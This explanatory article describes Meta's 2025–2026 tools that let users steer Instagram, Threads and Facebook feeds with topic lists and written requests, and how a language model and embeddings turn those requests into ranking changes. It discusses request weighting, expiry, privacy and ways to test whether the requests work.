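The first tool, Your Algorithm, started on Reels, Instagram's short-video feed. Meta began testing it in October 2025 and opened it to all users in the United States in December, according to Social Media Today. An icon at the top of the Reels feed opens a list of topics that Instagram has inferred from the user's activity. Users can remove topics, add their own, and tap one to see examples of the videos it covers. Instagram later extended the tool to Explore and, in June 2026, to the main feed. All three share one list, so a change made in Explore also affects Reels.

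Threads, Meta's text-based social network, has more than 400 million monthly users. On February 11, 2026, it introduced Dear Algo in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Users write a public post that begins with those two words, such as "Dear algo, show me more posts about podcasts", and their feed changes for three days. They can also repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed (PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*). On June 16, Threads added Your Algo, which takes private requests and lets users choose whether they last one, three or seven days (Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026)).

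Facebook announced its version of Your Algorithm on October 13, 2026, for both its main feed and Reels. Users open it from the menu on any post and can then edit their topics or write a request in a chat box. After someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked. Meta called the feature "an algorithm you can actually talk to", as quoted in Sunil's *Meta launches 'Your Algorithm' on Facebook* (2026).

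### From a sentence to a new order

A Facebook user might write "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos", an example from *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, an essay by a researcher of news recommenders (Trattner, 2026). A language model first has to turn this request into something the ranking system can use.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained the technical background in a June 2026 statement, which Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces. Recommenders have long stored each post as an embedding, a list of numbers that works like coordinates on a map, with similar posts close together. For example, a photo of the actor Colman Domingo in a notable outfit lies near a video about menswear by his stylist, and both lie near the topic "men's fashion". People could not read these coordinates, but language models can now name a cluster of posts in ordinary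 words, which lets Instagram show people a list of their inferred interests.

A written request can use the same map in the other direction. The system finds the coordinates of the topic and measures how close each post is. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, though Meta may use another:

match(i) = (e(i) · t)/(‖e(i)‖ · ‖t‖)

Here e(i) is the embedding of post i and t is the topic's embedding. For example, with two coordinates, if "disasters" is at (1, 0) and a video of a flood is at (0.8, 0.6), the match is 0.8. A recipe at (0, 1) has a match of 0.

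Measuring how close a post is to a topic isn't enough for the request in the example, because the local newspaper's own report on the flood is also close to "disasters". The language model has to split the request into one instruction about a source and one about a subject, and decide which takes priority when a post falls under both. Trattner recommends that the app show users how it has interpreted a request and let them correct it.

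Language models also help when data is scarce. In 2022, Facebook added "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, which it later renamed "Interested" and "Not interested" (Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022)). In a technical post about the buttons, Meta (2022) said it had to train a model on far fewer examples than the billions that likes provide. A language model has enough general knowledge to connect bouldering with climbing, so it can interpret one person's request without learning from thousands of similar ones.

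In the last step, the system uses the request to help rank posts. According to Trattner, Meta says that it combines the request with existing signals and that recommendations can change within the same session. Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide for marketers, gives viewing and engagement as examples of these signals.

### How much a request counts

The effect of a request depends mainly on how much weight it gets relative to the user's behaviour. When Meta launched Dear Algo, it did not disclose this weight or what happens when two requests conflict, according to PPC Land. The October announcement for Facebook gave no formula either, according to Postoria. In November, Meta's engineers said that a topic gets extra weight for a limited period after a Facebook user adds it, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*.

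One simple way to include a request for less of something would be to subtract a term from the usual score:

score(u, i) = engagement score(u, i) − r · match(i)

The company chooses r, the weight of the request. In the table, the flood video has a match of 0.8 and the newspaper's story about a school has a match of 0. (The scores and weights are invented.)

| | No request | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.5, after the user watches more disaster videos |
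|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood video | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Story about a school | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The request puts the school story first only at the higher weight. Even then, if the user watches a few more disaster videos, the flood video's engagement score might rise from 0.60 to 0.80. Its final score would be 0.40, enough to put it first again while the request is still in force. The user couldn't tell whether the app had misread the request, dropped it, or let the engagement score outweigh it.

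Trattner considers such conflicts between an instruction and later behaviour the most pressing question about these tools. His essay describes someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing posts about the illness because the reader gave it so much attention. A request to stop should end this, but it may not if the system treats the request as one signal among many.

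Requests are likely to work best for new interests, because the person's record contains little to contradict them. If someone adds bouldering to their topics, a temporary boost lets the recommender show a few videos and measure how the person reacts. After that, the recommender can rely on clicks and viewing time. Facebook's "Show more" button worked similarly in 2022, raising a post's ranking score only temporarily (Search Engine Land's *Facebook offers new ways to customize your feed*).

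A temporary boost is much less useful to someone who wants to change a habit. A person may ask for more documentaries because they regret watching so many prank videos, and still choose the pranks when they are tired. When the boost ends, their viewing will still signal a preference for pranks. These users have the most to gain from stating what they want, because their stated and revealed preferences differ most, but a request that behaviour can outweigh may help them least.

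Platforms have good reasons to consider behaviour alongside requests. People often describe their wishes incompletely, and if someone asks for more chess but skips every chess video, showing them more probably won't help. This argument is weaker for requests to see *less* of something, because someone who keeps watching videos they asked not to see may have hoped the tool would help them stop.

Meta also still relies on users' behaviour for larger decisions. In a July 2026 post reproduced in Releasebot's *Facebook Updates & Release Notes*, it wrote that "people show us what they want through how they use the app". The post announced a test that would open Facebook directly in full-screen video for people who Meta judged wanted more video, with the option to opt out. Three months later, Meta was inviting users to tell Facebook what they wanted, but mainly about the subjects of posts rather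 than the design of the app.

### Public posts and private settings

Dear Algo requests are visible to everyone, so people can discover the feature by seeing others use it. Someone who can't describe what they want can repost a friend's well-written request, which takes even less effort than subscribing to a custom feed on Bluesky.

However, people may have private reasons for a request. Someone trying to drink less might want fewer posts about cocktails, and someone who has lost a pregnancy might want fewer about babies. With Dear Algo, they would have to make that request publicly. Public requests are also a less reliable guide to what people want, because they double as messages to an audience. As with Facebook's reactions, a person might post one to make a joke or show what they care about. Your Algo removed these problems four months later by making requests private, but this also made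 them harder to share.

Meta can still see requests that are private from other users. PPC Land notes that the company did not specify whether it also uses Dear Algo requests for long-term profiles or ad targeting. This matters more for written requests than for clicks, since people may reveal in one sentence something the system could otherwise only have guessed.

### Requests that expire

Meta presented Dear Algo as a tool for temporary interests, such as following a live basketball game or avoiding posts about a television series before watching it. An expiry date is convenient for these uses because users don't have to remember to cancel the request. Expiry also prevents the "preference debt" that Goyal and colleagues described in custom feeds.

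Because requests expire, someone who always wants less stressful news would have to renew a three-day request about 122 times a year, or a seven-day request about 52 times. If they forget, the system might treat the lapse as a sign that they no longer mind stressful news. Adding a setting with no end date to the three short ones would solve this.

The duration people choose, and whether they renew it, can also suggest how lasting their interest is. Someone who asks for a week of baseball and renews the request three times probably has a lasting interest, while someone who asks for a single day probably wants to follow one game. A platform could suggest a permanent setting after several renewals.

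A request may also affect the feed after it expires. Suppose someone asks for three days of basketball and likes 20 of the extra posts. Unless Threads excludes those likes, they count as evidence of an interest in basketball, and the feed may contain more of it a week later than before the request. Gauthier and colleagues found a similar effect on X, where people who had tried the algorithmic feed kept following accounts they had discovered there. A request for less of a subject would have a weaker lasting effect, because the user's earlier clicks on it would still be on record. PPC Land notes that Meta did not explain what happens after the three days.

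### Lists of interests and follow-up questions

Instagram's list means users don't have to think of every topic themselves. It is easier to notice that "celebrity divorces" doesn't belong on a list than to remember to mention it in a request. The list also shows users some of what the recommender has inferred about them, while people who steer a feed by swiping have to guess. If a topic appears on the list after a single search, users can remove it before it dominates their feed.

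But the list doesn't show why Instagram inferred a topic. An illness that someone read about out of fear would look the same as a hobby. Removing a topic may also be temporary. Trattner points out that a person who deletes an inferred interest may expect it to stay deleted, while a system that keeps learning from behaviour could infer it again. Instagram's older option to reset all recommendations, announced in 2024, is temporary by design, since personalisation starts again with the user's next actions. That is reasonable for someone who wants to start afresh, but a reset is a poor way to correct one wrong inference because it also discards all the right ones.

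Facebook's follow-up questions let people explain a "Not interested" while the post is in front of them, so they can answer "I like the singer but not the gossip" without having to invent a general rule. Facebook says only that it "may ask" such questions (Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*), so users can't count on a chance to explain. It also asks only people who press one of the buttons.

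### What users can't ask for

When Your Algorithm reached Instagram's main feed, users could not use it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow, Bell (2026) reported in the Engadget article *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. Mosseri wrote the same month that topics were only the start, and that Instagram was working on letting users request people, moods and types of content.

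This omission is awkward given Mosseri's reasons for building Your Algorithm. In the same statement, he argued that following an account used to be a meaningful way for people to shape what they saw, but that as recommended posts filled the main feed, "that tool quietly stopped working" and people felt less in control. Your Algorithm gives them a new way to influence the recommendations, but it doesn't restore the influence they had through following accounts.

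Mosseri gave no direct reason for starting with topics. The technology he described may be part of the reason, since language models are good at naming clusters of similar posts, and a person's friends don't form such a cluster. But it can't be the whole reason, because Instagram already records whom each user follows and could rank friends' posts higher without a language model. Mosseri also thinks a feed of friends' posts would be dull, since people now share personal moments mostly in stories and private messages. That would explain why Instagram doesn't show more of these posts by default, but not why users shouldn't be able to ask for them.

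Users who want more from the accounts they follow have to use other features. Meta's *User Control*, a guide updated in March 2026, lists a chronological feed, a feed of favourite accounts, and custom feeds on Threads that users can limit to specific people. These are separate from the ranked feed, so users can't use them to see more posts from friends while keeping that feed's recommendations. The guide also lists an option to "snooze" suggested posts for 30 days, which makes room for more posts from followed accounts but removes all suggestions during that time.

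At the end of June, Mosseri described further experiments with Your Algorithm, including letting users open it by pulling down the home screen and showing it between Reels. These would make the tool easier to find. But Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, judged that the experiments still failed to address some of users' biggest requests.

### Similar tools on TikTok

TikTok's Manage Topics page, which dates from 2024, lets users adjust broad topics such as sports, travel, humour and current affairs with sliders. In 2025 TikTok added keyword filters that use AI to catch related words, so a filter for "remodeling" also covers "renovation", according to Ammon News. Google has also begun to give users more control in Search and in Discover, its feed of recommended articles, according to The National (2026).

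Sliders are easier to understand than a text box because users can see all the options, and TikTok describes what each topic includes. They are also much coarser, since a user can ask for less sport but not for less football during the transfer season. TikTok is clearer about the limits of its sliders than Meta is in its slogan. According to Trattner, TikTok tells users that the topic controls don't eliminate a subject entirely.

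### Advice to the ranking system

A written request through Your Algorithm or Dear Algo adjusts the predicted ranking, whereas a chronological feed replaces it. Both tools look like controls, and Meta's guide groups them with the chronological feed as ways to customise a feed. But in their effect on ranking, requests are closer to survey answers or "Not interested", which the guide describes as feedback that the recommendation systems take into account.

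One practical reason for a company not to treat every request as binding is that its model can mislabel posts. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate posts are about disasters, and that a model correctly identifies 90% of them but also mislabels 5% of the others. A strict filter would hide 45 posts about disasters and about 48 posts about something else, so more than half of the hidden posts would be unrelated to the request. If the system only lowered the scores of these posts, the mistakes would do less damage, because a mislabelled post from a close friend could still reach the top.

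Social Media Today points out that recommendations keep people scrolling through Reels for longer, so letting users adjust them could reduce engagement. It argues that the risk is small because few people change such settings and the tools mainly reassure users that they could. Mosseri, on the other hand, wrote that giving people more say is in Instagram's business interest.

Trattner proposes a compromise in which an app lets users choose between seeing less of a subject, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. A pause or exclusion would hold for its stated duration, even if the user read a related article in the meantime. A request to see less could keep adapting to the user's behaviour, as long as the app made this clear. The classifier would still make mistakes, but users who chose a strict exclusion would have accepted that risk.

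The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend that feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects, according to Trattner. Responding within a session, as Facebook promises to do, would count as swift, but a request on Threads ends after at most seven days, so its effect would not count as lasting. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when assessing whether platforms comply with the Digital Services Act.

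### Testing whether requests work

Meta does not seem to have published figures on how many people use these tools. Social Media Today predicts that few will, but gives no figures to support this. Chris Cox, a Meta executive, called the Reels version "quite powerful" at launch but offered no measurements. There also appear to be no independent tests. In November 2026, Trattner described testing such corrections over time as the next step.

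A request may change the feed immediately and impress the user, but the effect may fade by the next day, so an immediate change is not enough to show that the request works. Trattner wants researchers to check whether an excluded topic returns too early and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline.

The baseline is important because interest in many subjects falls without any request. Suppose disaster videos make up 10% of a user's feed just after an earthquake and 4% a week after the user asks for fewer. If the share fell to 5% for similar users who asked for nothing, the request reduced it by only 20%, from 5% to 4%, and not by the full 60% from 10% to 4%.

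Researchers could adapt the method that Kaplan and colleagues used on TikTok, where they gave new accounts identical viewing histories. Half of the accounts would ask for less of a subject, and the other half would send no request. Some accounts in each half would keep watching that subject whenever it appeared, while the rest would skip it. If the request had little effect on the accounts that kept watching, behaviour was outweighing it. For requests with an end date, the test should run for some weeks after that date to see whether the feed returns to what it would have been without the request.
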